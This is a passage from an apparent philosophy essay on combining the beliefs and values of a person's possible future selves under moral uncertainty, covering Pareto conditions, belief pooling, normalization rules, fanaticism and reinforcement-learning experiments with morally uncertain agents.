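In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues that agreement of this kind doesn't deserve respect even in a society. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* because people agree on what to do but not on the reasons.

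Mongin argues that a decision-maker needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The reasons have to come from the citizens, but the citizens' reasons contradict each other, so their agreement doesn't count for or against building the bridge. He also shows that such cases are very common. Under Savage's axioms, if two people have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will both prefer one gamble to another for opposite reasons.

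Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −5 and not fighting 0, and each is at least 85 percent confident of winning. They can't both be right about their chances, and they wouldn't fight if they had similar beliefs.

The gentlemen might reasonably object that nobody else should overrule a choice they both made. In *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Metschl thinks it is unclear how far a planner may dismiss such an objection. But possible selves can't make it. Mira's case is closer to an example from Howard Raiffa that Gilboa and colleagues cite, in which a decision-maker consults experts about both what is likely and what is desirable. All the experts may prefer one option even though another is better according to the averages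 of their probabilities and utilities. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

The selves no longer both favor going to court once they use the same probability for the will, whatever probability Mira settles on. If that probability is q, going to court is worth 2q − 1 by Self 1's values and 1 − 2q by Self 2's. These add up to zero, so they can't both be more than 0.1. If the selves' beliefs differ only because they happened to read different things, their original agreement gives Mira no reason to go to court.

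But the beliefs might not be accidents. Suppose Mira's father might have written a letter releasing her from the promise and confirming that he wanted the charity to have the farm. If the letter exists, the court would probably uphold the will, and Mira would probably become Self 1 on reflection. If it doesn't, the will would probably fail, and she would probably become Self 2. The 0.9 and 0.1 could then be her own probabilities that the court upholds the will, given that Self 1's values are hers and given that Self 2's are, respectively.

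In that case, Mira should go to court. She expects to get 0.8 by her own reflected values, whichever self's values those are, and the agreement is not spurious. The probability that Self 1's values are hers rises from 0.6 to 0.93 if the will turns out to be valid, and falls to 0.14 if it turns out to be invalid. The court therefore tends to give the farm to whichever side she would favor on reflection. Averaging beliefs and utilities separately leaves out this connection between the ruling and her values.

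The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the value of giving the farm to the charity now depends on whether the will is valid. Mongin and Pivato object to allowing this dependence because preferences then no longer determine a unique set of probabilities, but Mira isn't trying to infer her probabilities from her choices.

If the selves' beliefs are conditional probabilities of this kind, Mira's present probability that the will is valid must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it is far from that, the explanation fails. It also fails if no run of reflection is privileged and she isn't going to go through one, because then there is no fact about which self's values are hers, and the letter can't be evidence of one.

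### Restricting the Pareto condition

If the selves' agreement is spurious, Mira can use a weaker Pareto condition that doesn't apply to such agreement. Gilboa and colleagues propose one that covers only options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that society meets this condition if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its beliefs are a linear pool of their beliefs.

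Surprisingly, a condition about options on which beliefs agree determines how to pool beliefs that differ. The proof starts with an event to which both selves give a probability of one half. Given two outcomes that the aggregate doesn't consider equally good, one bet gives the first if the event happens and the second otherwise, and another bet does the reverse. Both selves are indifferent between the bets, so the aggregate must be indifferent too, which is possible only if it also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues then extend this result to every event, using the fact that Savage's events can be divided as finely as we like.

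The condition allows Mira to settle, because the selves disagree about the court's verdict. It doesn't determine the weights, and without a stronger version of the condition, some of them could be negative. The weights on beliefs can also differ from the weights on values.

Isaac Levi proposed another restriction, which Metschl describes. Each person evaluates the options using everyone else's probabilities as well as their own, and a preference is *robust* if it holds under all of them. The preference for going to court is not robust, because Self 1 would expect −0.8 using Self 2's probability. If all the selves share a robust preference and all the weights are positive, a linear pool combined with a weighted sum of utilities always respects that preference. This is because each option's expected value is a weighted average over every pairing of one self's values with its own or another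 self's beliefs, and the preferred option does better in every pairing.

Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, Mira's father wrote three wills, and she gives the first and third a 49 percent chance each of being the valid one, and the second 2 percent. In one run of reflection, she would find a document that rules out the third will, and in another, she would find one that rules out the first. Each reflected self then gives the second will a 4 percent chance. Both agree that a bet that pays unless the second will is valid has a 96 percent chance of paying, so both would take it. But the two documents together show that the second will is valid, so the bet is certain to lose.

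The restricted condition still requires Mira to take the bet, because the selves agree on its chances. The bet also passes Levi's test. So neither restriction is safe if the selves have different evidence, though Mira can avoid the mistake if she knows which documents they would find.

Keeping a range of probabilities doesn't remove spurious unanimity either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 possible, but still agree on a policy because their tastes and beliefs both differ. Mira's selves could do the same if each accepted a gamble whenever some probability in the range supported it. Self 1 could use 0.8 to justify going to court, and Self 2 could use 0.2. The paper avoids the resulting impossibility by applying the Pareto condition only where people's tastes agree. That would be a severe restriction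 for Mira, whose selves mainly disagree about what matters.

### Staying consistent while learning

Linear pooling with fixed weights also makes Mira inconsistent when she learns something. Dietrich shows what this does to a group's choices in a variation on the duel. The first gentleman gives winning a utility of 1 and losing −5, while the more reckless second gives them 1 and 0. The first may be the stronger man, the second may be, or the second may have a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that the second has no better weapon. Not fighting is worth 0, and the duel has these values for the group:

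| Pooling rule | Before the news | If they update, then pool | If they pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Logarithmic | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under linear pooling, the group would plan to fight if it learned there was no better weapon, but then refuse to fight once it learned this, whereas under logarithmic pooling it would carry out its plan.

Dietrich proves that this difference is general. He assumes that the group follows expected utility theory and that its preferences change continuously with its members' preferences. He also assumes that when everyone learns a fact, the group's preferences change just as they would if it updated its old beliefs on that fact. His last assumption is a very weak Pareto condition, which applies only when the members share all their beliefs. Under these assumptions, the group must add its members' utilities and pool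 their beliefs logarithmically. The members' weights may depend on their values but not on their beliefs.

The theorem excludes cases with exactly two possible states, such as a valid and an invalid will. Linear pooling passes the test in these cases too, because once Mira learns which state she is in, no uncertainty is left to pool. But in a real lawsuit, documents and witnesses give only partial information, so the difference between the rules matters.

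The drawback is that the group can override a probability its members agree on. In the clinic example, both selves gave closure for lack of money a 10 percent chance, but the logarithmic pool gave it about 13 percent. Suppose Mira can pay $120 for insurance that pays $1,000 if the clinic closes for that reason, and both selves value the money equally. Each self values the insurance at only $100, using either self's beliefs, but Mira values it at about $131 and buys it. Her choice violates both the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues and Levi's robust one.

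Dietrich defends this by arguing that people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Some people might believe that leaving the European Union would harm Britain's economy because they think government advisers said so and are reliable. Others might believe it because they think the advisers denied it but were mistaken. Their agreement is also a kind of spurious unanimity. This is a good reason not to respect every shared probability, but it doesn't justify buying the insurance if Mira's selves agree about the clinic's finances for the same reasons.

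Dietrich conjectures that if a group is consistent in his sense and meets the restricted Pareto condition, a single member must determine its beliefs. Mira may not have to make this choice, because she can update the weights in a linear pool according to how well each self predicted the evidence. In the duel, the first gentleman gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so the weights on their beliefs change from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. The duel is worth 0.08 after the news, as the group had planned. Dietrich's theorem doesn't cover this method, because the new weights depend on the selves' earlier beliefs.

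### Fixing the weights on beliefs and values

The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues would let Mira use different weights every time her selves' preferences changed. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that the theorem may then place no restriction on society's utility function. When there are at least as many people as outcomes, suitable weights can usually produce any utility function.

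Brandl removes this freedom with conditions that connect society's preferences in different cases. The main new condition applies when society is indifferent between two options and one person has no preferences at all. If that person comes to prefer one of the options, and gives each possible outcome of either option the same probability as society did, then society must come to prefer that option too. Brandl also adapts Dhillon and Mertens's condition that options everyone considers redundant shouldn't affect the ranking of the others.

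The remaining conditions are that society is indifferent if everyone is, that nobody can impose their beliefs on it, that its preferences change continuously, and that it treats everyone alike. The only rule that meets all the conditions averages people's beliefs, rescales each person's utilities to the same range, and adds the rescaled utilities. The theorem excludes cases in which any two people's utilities are either the same or exactly opposite.

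Mira can't treat her two possible selves alike, because one is more likely than the other. Without the requirement of equal treatment, each self has one fixed positive weight for its beliefs and another for its utilities. Mira could use 0.6 and 0.4 as the weights for utilities, and set the weights for beliefs by how well informed each self would be. But Brandl's proof requires at least three selves and four outcomes, and whether the result holds for two selves is an open question.

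The theorem also sets k by range normalization, so the earlier objections to that method apply here. Brandl's conditions also don't determine when Mira should update her weights on beliefs in response to what she learns. If she updates them after hearing from the charity's auditor, she moves from one rule that meets the conditions to another.

### Treating beliefs and values as separate problems

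Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that a single theorem shouldn't determine both kinds of weights, because what a group should believe is an epistemic question and how it should weigh its members' interests is an ethical one. They also think different ways of pooling beliefs suit different contexts. They therefore look for a Pareto condition that supports a weighted sum of utilities without restricting the group's beliefs.

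Pivato and Tchouante's condition relies on events about which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Mira's selves might disagree about how much rain will fall next July, but if the rainfall were measured precisely enough, both would give each possible value of its tenth decimal digit a probability of about 10 percent. Their probabilities would be even closer for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante require the group to respect unanimous preferences only in the limit of a sequence of bets on such events. They prove that this condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities but doesn't restrict the group's beliefs.

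A separate condition covers options with only two possible outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If the group's members follow expected utility theory, this condition requires the group's beliefs to be a weighted average of the members' beliefs. Mira can accept the condition on values and reject this one. She has good reason to reject it, because accepting it would commit her to the losing bet in the example of the three wills.

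This approach suits Mira well because her questions about beliefs and values are different. The probability that she would become Self 1 may be a good weight for Self 1's values, but it is a poor measure of how much Self 1 knows about wills. If the selves would find different documents, she can combine the evidence. If they rely on rival forecasting methods, she can use a linear pool and update its weights. If their beliefs just reflect what they happened to read, she can ignore those beliefs and judge the will for herself. But the approach gives her no way to determine which case she is in or what k should be.

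The separation would mislead her in the case of her father's letter, because the validity of the will is evidence about which values are hers. She has to work out what each self should expect before she averages. Even if she correctly judged the chance that the will is valid to be 0.58, multiplying it by her averaged utilities would make going to court worth only 0.03 instead of 0.8.

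## Choosing the rule and checking what it recommends

Even if Mira separates her questions about beliefs from those about values, she still has to choose a rule for the values, and the rules lead to different decisions. With her original four options, she keeps the farm under range normalization, which sets k at 1, but sells it under variance normalization, which sets k at 0.707. Self 1 would want her to use variance normalization, and Self 2 would want range normalization.

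### Who chooses the rule

If the selves choose the rule, their disagreement about the farm becomes a disagreement about rules. Mira can't settle it by telling them to use the best procedure, because they disagree about which procedure is best.

She also can't choose a rule by looking for one that selects itself. Suppose she judges each rule by the option it leads to. If she keeps k at 1, c beats a, so she should use the range method. If she keeps k at 0.707, a beats c, so she should use the variance method. Each method therefore selects itself. But if she rescales the utilities for this new choice, which has only two options, both methods favor the option the likelier self prefers, and so select the variance method. Someone who started with the range method would then have to give it up.

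Mira has to use her views about procedures and her views about cases to correct each other. If a rule she liked required something dreadful, she could reasonably reject the rule. If she just used the rule she now finds most sensible, her present views about procedures would override everything else she cares about, including the promise, and it is hard to see why they should.

### Uncertainty about rules, and about rules for choosing rules

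Mira might instead treat her doubt about rules as another uncertainty and use a higher rule to handle it, but she could then doubt that rule too. *Should You Look Before You Leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a hypothetical adviser, Tim, who offers a meta-rule, A, and then a meta-meta-rule, AA. If A and AA conflict, it is unclear which to follow, and there seems to be no limit to how many further rules Tim might need.

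The regress is sometimes harmless. Suppose Mira knows that k is 0.7 and that the selves' zeros match, but is evenly split between two rules. One scores an option by its expected value. The other is more cautious and scores it by the average of its expected value and its worst possible value. At the first level, the rules rank a and c differently. At the second level, she treats each option's two first-level scores as equally likely and applies both rules to them. She repeats this step at each higher level.

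| Level | a, expected value | a, cautious | c, expected value | c, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.555 | 0.553 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.553 | 0.553 |

Both rules favor c by the second level, and the scores for each option converge on a single number. Scores provably always converge under the following conditions. The person must give positive probability to only finitely many rules, and each rule must score every option in every case, on one common scale. Small changes in the scores at one level must make only small changes at the next. The same rule must be correct at every level, so that the person's probabilities for the rules stay the same. Whenever the possible scores for an option differ, its overall score must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest.

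The last condition makes the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrink at every level, and the gap approaches zero. If it approached a positive width instead, applying the rules at that limit would shrink it further. Because the rules are continuous, applying them just before the limit would also take the gap below that width, which contradicts the assumption that the gap shrinks toward it.

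Mira can't always find the answer by going up a few levels until the rules give the same ranking. Suppose another option is worth exactly 0.4 to both selves. At every finite level, the expected-value rule ranks option a above it and the cautious rule ranks option a below it, but in the limit the two options are equally good.

The condition about compromise also excludes some familiar rules. Suppose Mira is 99 percent confident in expected value and 1 percent confident in *maximin*, which scores an option by its worst possible value. Option a's worst value is 0, so each level lowers its expected-value score by 1 percent. After about 400 levels, the score falls below 0.01, and she would have to prefer an option that both selves value at only 0.01 over option a. If she also gives some probability to the rule that scores an option by its best possible value, the scores for option a range from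 0 to 1 at every level and never converge.

The need for a common scale is a more serious limitation for Mira. In 2014 William MacAskill gave an example in which two options swap scores at every level forever, because the person rescales the scores each time and one of the rules uses square roots. The reply is that the scale must stay fixed across levels and a rule isn't well defined if its recommendation depends on the choice of unit. This seems right, but Mira is unsure which rule to use largely because she doesn't know k. If she treats the range and variance methods as rival estimates of k and averages them, the two-envelopes problem returns. My Favourite Theory only selects an option, so it gives her no score to average.

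Mira may not need to consider the higher levels at all. Christian Tarsney argued in 2017 that a decision is justified as long as the person is in some sense trying their best to do the right thing, and that limited people can't be required to work through an infinite hierarchy. Another answer is that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe about norms, so it can bind a person who isn't certain of it. Either answer would let Mira stop, but neither is a reason to stop at range or variance normalization in particular.

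### Seven checks

Mira can still test each rule by changing something that shouldn't matter, or by looking for a result that she could not accept.

She can start by multiplying one self's utilities by ten. If the verdict changes, the rule depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Simply adding the numbers in her table fails this check, but a weighted sum passes if k is derived from the content of the selves' values, because k then shrinks by a factor of ten.

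Next she can list an option twice, once with the farm gate open and once with it shut. If the verdict reverses, it depends on how finely she described the options. She can also add an option that nobody would choose, such as selling to the unwelcome neighbor. If this changes her ranking of the others, the rule's exchange rate depends on the list of options rather than on what the selves care about.

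If all the selves prefer one option and the rule selects another, the rule may be making every self worse off for no benefit. But Mira should first check whether their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs, because overruling it can then be correct.

She can then compare the plan she would make before learning something with the choice she would make afterward. If they differ for no good reason, she may end up with a result that every self considers worse than one she could have had. She can also split Self 1 into two selves who differ only about which disease to fight, to test whether the rule responds to probability or to the number of selves she lists. Finally, she can give a very unlikely self enormous stakes and see what the rule recommends.

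The table covers the main rules for cases where the selves agree about the facts and normalization is done separately for each decision. The Nash product uses the selves' probabilities as exponents and their worst outcomes as the disagreement point.

| Rule | New unit | Option listed twice | Useless option | Shared preference | Learning | Self split in two | Enormous stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
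| Weighted sum, k from content | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Range normalization | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Variance normalization | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Borda count | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Likeliest self | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Self drawn at random | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
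| Nash product | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |

To pass the check on shared preferences, a rule only has to respect strict preferences that every self holds within one decision. The rule of following the likeliest self passes, even though it leaves Mira indifferent between b and c when Self 2 cares a great deal about that choice. Every rule except the weighted sum fails the check on learning in Gustafsson's example of the safe and risky options.

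If the selves also disagree about the facts, Mira has to check how she combines their beliefs. Logarithmic pooling passes the learning check, but it can change a probability that the selves share. Linear pooling keeps shared probabilities, but it passes the learning check only if she updates the weights.

One failure can matter more than several others, so counting passes isn't a good way to rank the rules. A weighted sum does well in the table partly because Mira is assumed to have found k. She can use the checks to reject a way of calculating k, but a method that passes them all could still give the wrong value.

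### A tiny probability of enormous stakes

The weighted sum fails the check for *fanaticism*. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) calls a decision theory fanatical if, for any sure gain, however large, it prefers some gamble that almost certainly yields nothing but has a tiny probability of a large enough finite gain. Barrett considers this extremely counterintuitive and thinks common sense requires a more moderate view.

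For example, suppose Mira has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming Self 3, who believes the farm's soil is sacred. To Self 3, plowing it is ten million times as bad as the gap between Self 1's best and worst options. Any buyer would plow the land, and so would Mira if she farmed it for income. Options a and c therefore each lose 10 points, and leaving the farm idle has the highest weighted sum. Self 1 thinks this is the worst of the four options, and Self 2 thinks it is no better than c.

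Infinite stakes are a worse problem because they can make an option's expected value undefined. As Baker explains, many people should give some probability to a view on which an option is infinitely good and some to a view on which it is infinitely bad. If every option's expected value is undefined, the rule can't rank any of them. A person could instead choose the option with the best net chance of an infinite gain, but then even a slight difference in that chance would outweigh any amount of finite suffering. Some number systems restore a ranking by letting us multiply and subtract infinite values consistently, but any theory with infinite stakes still outweighs all the theories with finite stakes.

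MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for values. One proposed solution is to put upper and lower limits on utility. Baker objects that a person can adopt such limits for their own utility, but can't impose them on every moral theory that might be true. Total utilitarianism has no such limits, and someone who gives it any probability has to include it.

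Mira is in a better position if her reflected values are just what she would come to care about. Human concern may well have a maximum strength, in which case Self 3 couldn't care ten million times as much about soil as Self 1 does about patients, whatever Self 3 said. Makins's method, which measures the person's own desires, limits the influence of extreme moral theories in a similar way. But Mira's scale then depends on how strongly she can feel. If one of her selves recognizes that a million deaths are much worse than a thousand but can't feel the difference, the strength of that self's feelings is a poor measure of what it values.

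Amplified selves are harder to rule out than a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for a wallet. The stranger is probably lying, and we have evidence about how often strangers lie. But an amplified Self 2 has the same preferences as the ordinary one, so those preferences give us no evidence against it. Suppose k could be 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and Mira must keep the farm however likely Self 1 is. To avoid this, she needs a reason to think that the probability of each value of k falls faster than k grows.

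She could reject fanaticism outright, but this also has a drawback. Suppose she is repeatedly offered a gain ten times as large in return for a 1 percent reduction in her chance of success. After 1,375 of these trades, her chance has fallen from certainty to below one in a million. If she accepts every trade and her preferences are transitive, she must prefer the final gamble to the sure gain she started with. To avoid this, she has to refuse at least one of the trades, even though each looks attractive.

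*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) lists refusing such trades among the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism. Another is that a person's ranking may depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. The person must also often refuse to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. This last drawback resembles failing the check on learning, which only the weighted sum passes among the rules in the table.

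Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism in full generality conflicts with three principles: preferences don't go in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome can be made better or worse. Mira may be able to deny the last principle for Self 2, since a promise she has fully kept can't be kept any better. But she can't deny it for Self 1 if curing one more patient is always an improvement.

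Rescaling passes this check, but like bargaining, it can still let an unlikely self decide if the likely one has much to lose. Suppose Self 1 has a probability of 99 percent and prefers a to c by 0.5. If we add an option that Self 1 values at −49, range normalization shrinks that preference to 0.01. If Self 2, with a probability of 1 percent, prefers c to a by 1 after normalization, c wins because Self 2's weighted preference is 0.01 and Self 1's is only 0.0099.

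### Trimming extreme scores and taking the median

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism by degree. For example, a rule is fanatical at the 5 percent level if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total probability of at most 5 percent that alone determine the ranking. The paper proves that expected choice-worthiness and maximin are both fanatical at every level, however small.

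Its running example is an imaginary firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The robot is 99 percent confident in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1 percent confident in a theory of duties that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The probability-weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room, which scores higher only under the unlikely theory.

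Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. A *trimmed mean* drops the theories with the most extreme scores for each option, up to a chosen share of probability at each end, and adds up the rest. It avoids fanaticism up to that share but not beyond it. The *highest median* ranks options by their middle score, weighted by probability, and is never fanatical. The robot goes left under the highest median, and also under the trimmed mean if it drops up to 10 percent at each end.

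The median has a drawback, which the paper acknowledges. Once one theory has more than half the probability, the other theories don't affect the result, however high the stakes. For Mira, using the median would amount to following the most likely self.

A less obvious fault of trimming is that it can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose three selves have probabilities of 10, 15 and 75 percent. They value option x at 100, 90 and 2, and option y at 80, 85 and 1, so all of them prefer x. If we trim up to 10 percent from each end, x loses the first self's score of 100, which reduces its total to 15. The second self gives y its highest score, and that self's 15 percent is too large to drop, so y keeps its full average of 21.5 and wins. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 raises x only to 16.7.

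The fault comes from dropping only whole selves. If we removed exactly 10 percent of the probability from each end, even if that meant removing part of a self, both options would lose the same amount of weight and x would win. This version would also pass the check on splitting a self. The original fails that check because it can keep a self with 15 percent of the probability but, if that self is split in half, must drop at least one of the halves.

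### Tests with simulated agents

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman implemented some of these rules in software for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They trained agents by trial and error in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. They split each agent's confidence between a utilitarian theory, which counted every harm, and a theory of duties, which mainly counted harms the agent caused. They then varied that split and the number of people on the track.

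"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" compares two rules. *Variance voting* equalizes the theories' average variance across the situations an agent could meet, so it is a form of broad normalization. *Nash voting*, which is different from the Nash product, gives each theory the same total number of votes, weights those votes by the agent's confidence in the theory, and trains a policy for each theory to decide how to use them.

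In the simplest problem, the agent could divert the trolley from several people toward one. Under Nash voting, the more probable theory always won, however many people were in danger, because neither theory gained by saving votes. When the agent faced two such problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the theories sometimes saved votes for it, and the stakes then affected the outcome. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome even when there was only one problem.

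In another problem, the agent could compromise by diverting the trolley toward two people. This was only slightly worse than pushing a man onto the track according to the utilitarian theory, and much better according to the theory of duties. Variance voting chose the compromise when the agent had similar confidence in the two theories. Nash voting almost never did, unless the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face.

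Variance voting failed when the experimenters added a "doomsday" option, which would harm a great many people and which both theories considered by far the worst. The agent never chose this option, but in many cases adding it changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected. When the theories are rescaled within a single decision with ten people on the track, adding the doomsday option raises the confidence in the utilitarian theory that the agent needs to divert the trolley from 50 percent to about 77 percent.

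The experiment confirmed that agents can learn to follow such rules, though training under Nash voting was often unstable. It couldn't show which rule is right, because the experimenters chose the numbers representing each theory. The doomsday result follows from the variance formula, so the trial illustrates the check on useless options more than it adds evidence.

*Accounting for Context* (June 2026) proposes that an agent adjust its confidence in each theory to the circumstances, separately for each action. It returns to the firefighting robot in a worked example and proofs, without running any software. The robot starts with 60 percent confidence in one theory and 40 percent in another. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under the first theory, and they score 4 and 3 under the second, so the left room scores higher under both.

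The robot has little computing power, so the proposal reduces the robot's confidence in any theory that requires calculating consequences. Both theories require this for the left room, so their weights stay at 60 and 40 percent. For the right room, the robot can apply the second theory using a simple rule about saving lives, so that theory's weight rises to 87 percent. The left room then scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room even though the left room is better according to both theories.

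The paper compares this to a case of Simpson's paradox in which women had higher admission rates than men in each department of a university but a lower rate overall, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. It concludes that violating the Pareto condition isn't a problem. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. The overall admission rates described two groups who had applied to different departments, whereas the robot is one agent that needs a single view of how likely each theory is to be right.

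If Mira did the same, she might give Self 1 a probability of 60 percent when she considered selling the farm and 13 percent when she considered keeping it. Both numbers could be correct only if the choice itself would affect which self she became. If she distrusts a self's estimate of what an option would achieve, she should correct the estimate and leave that self's probability unchanged.
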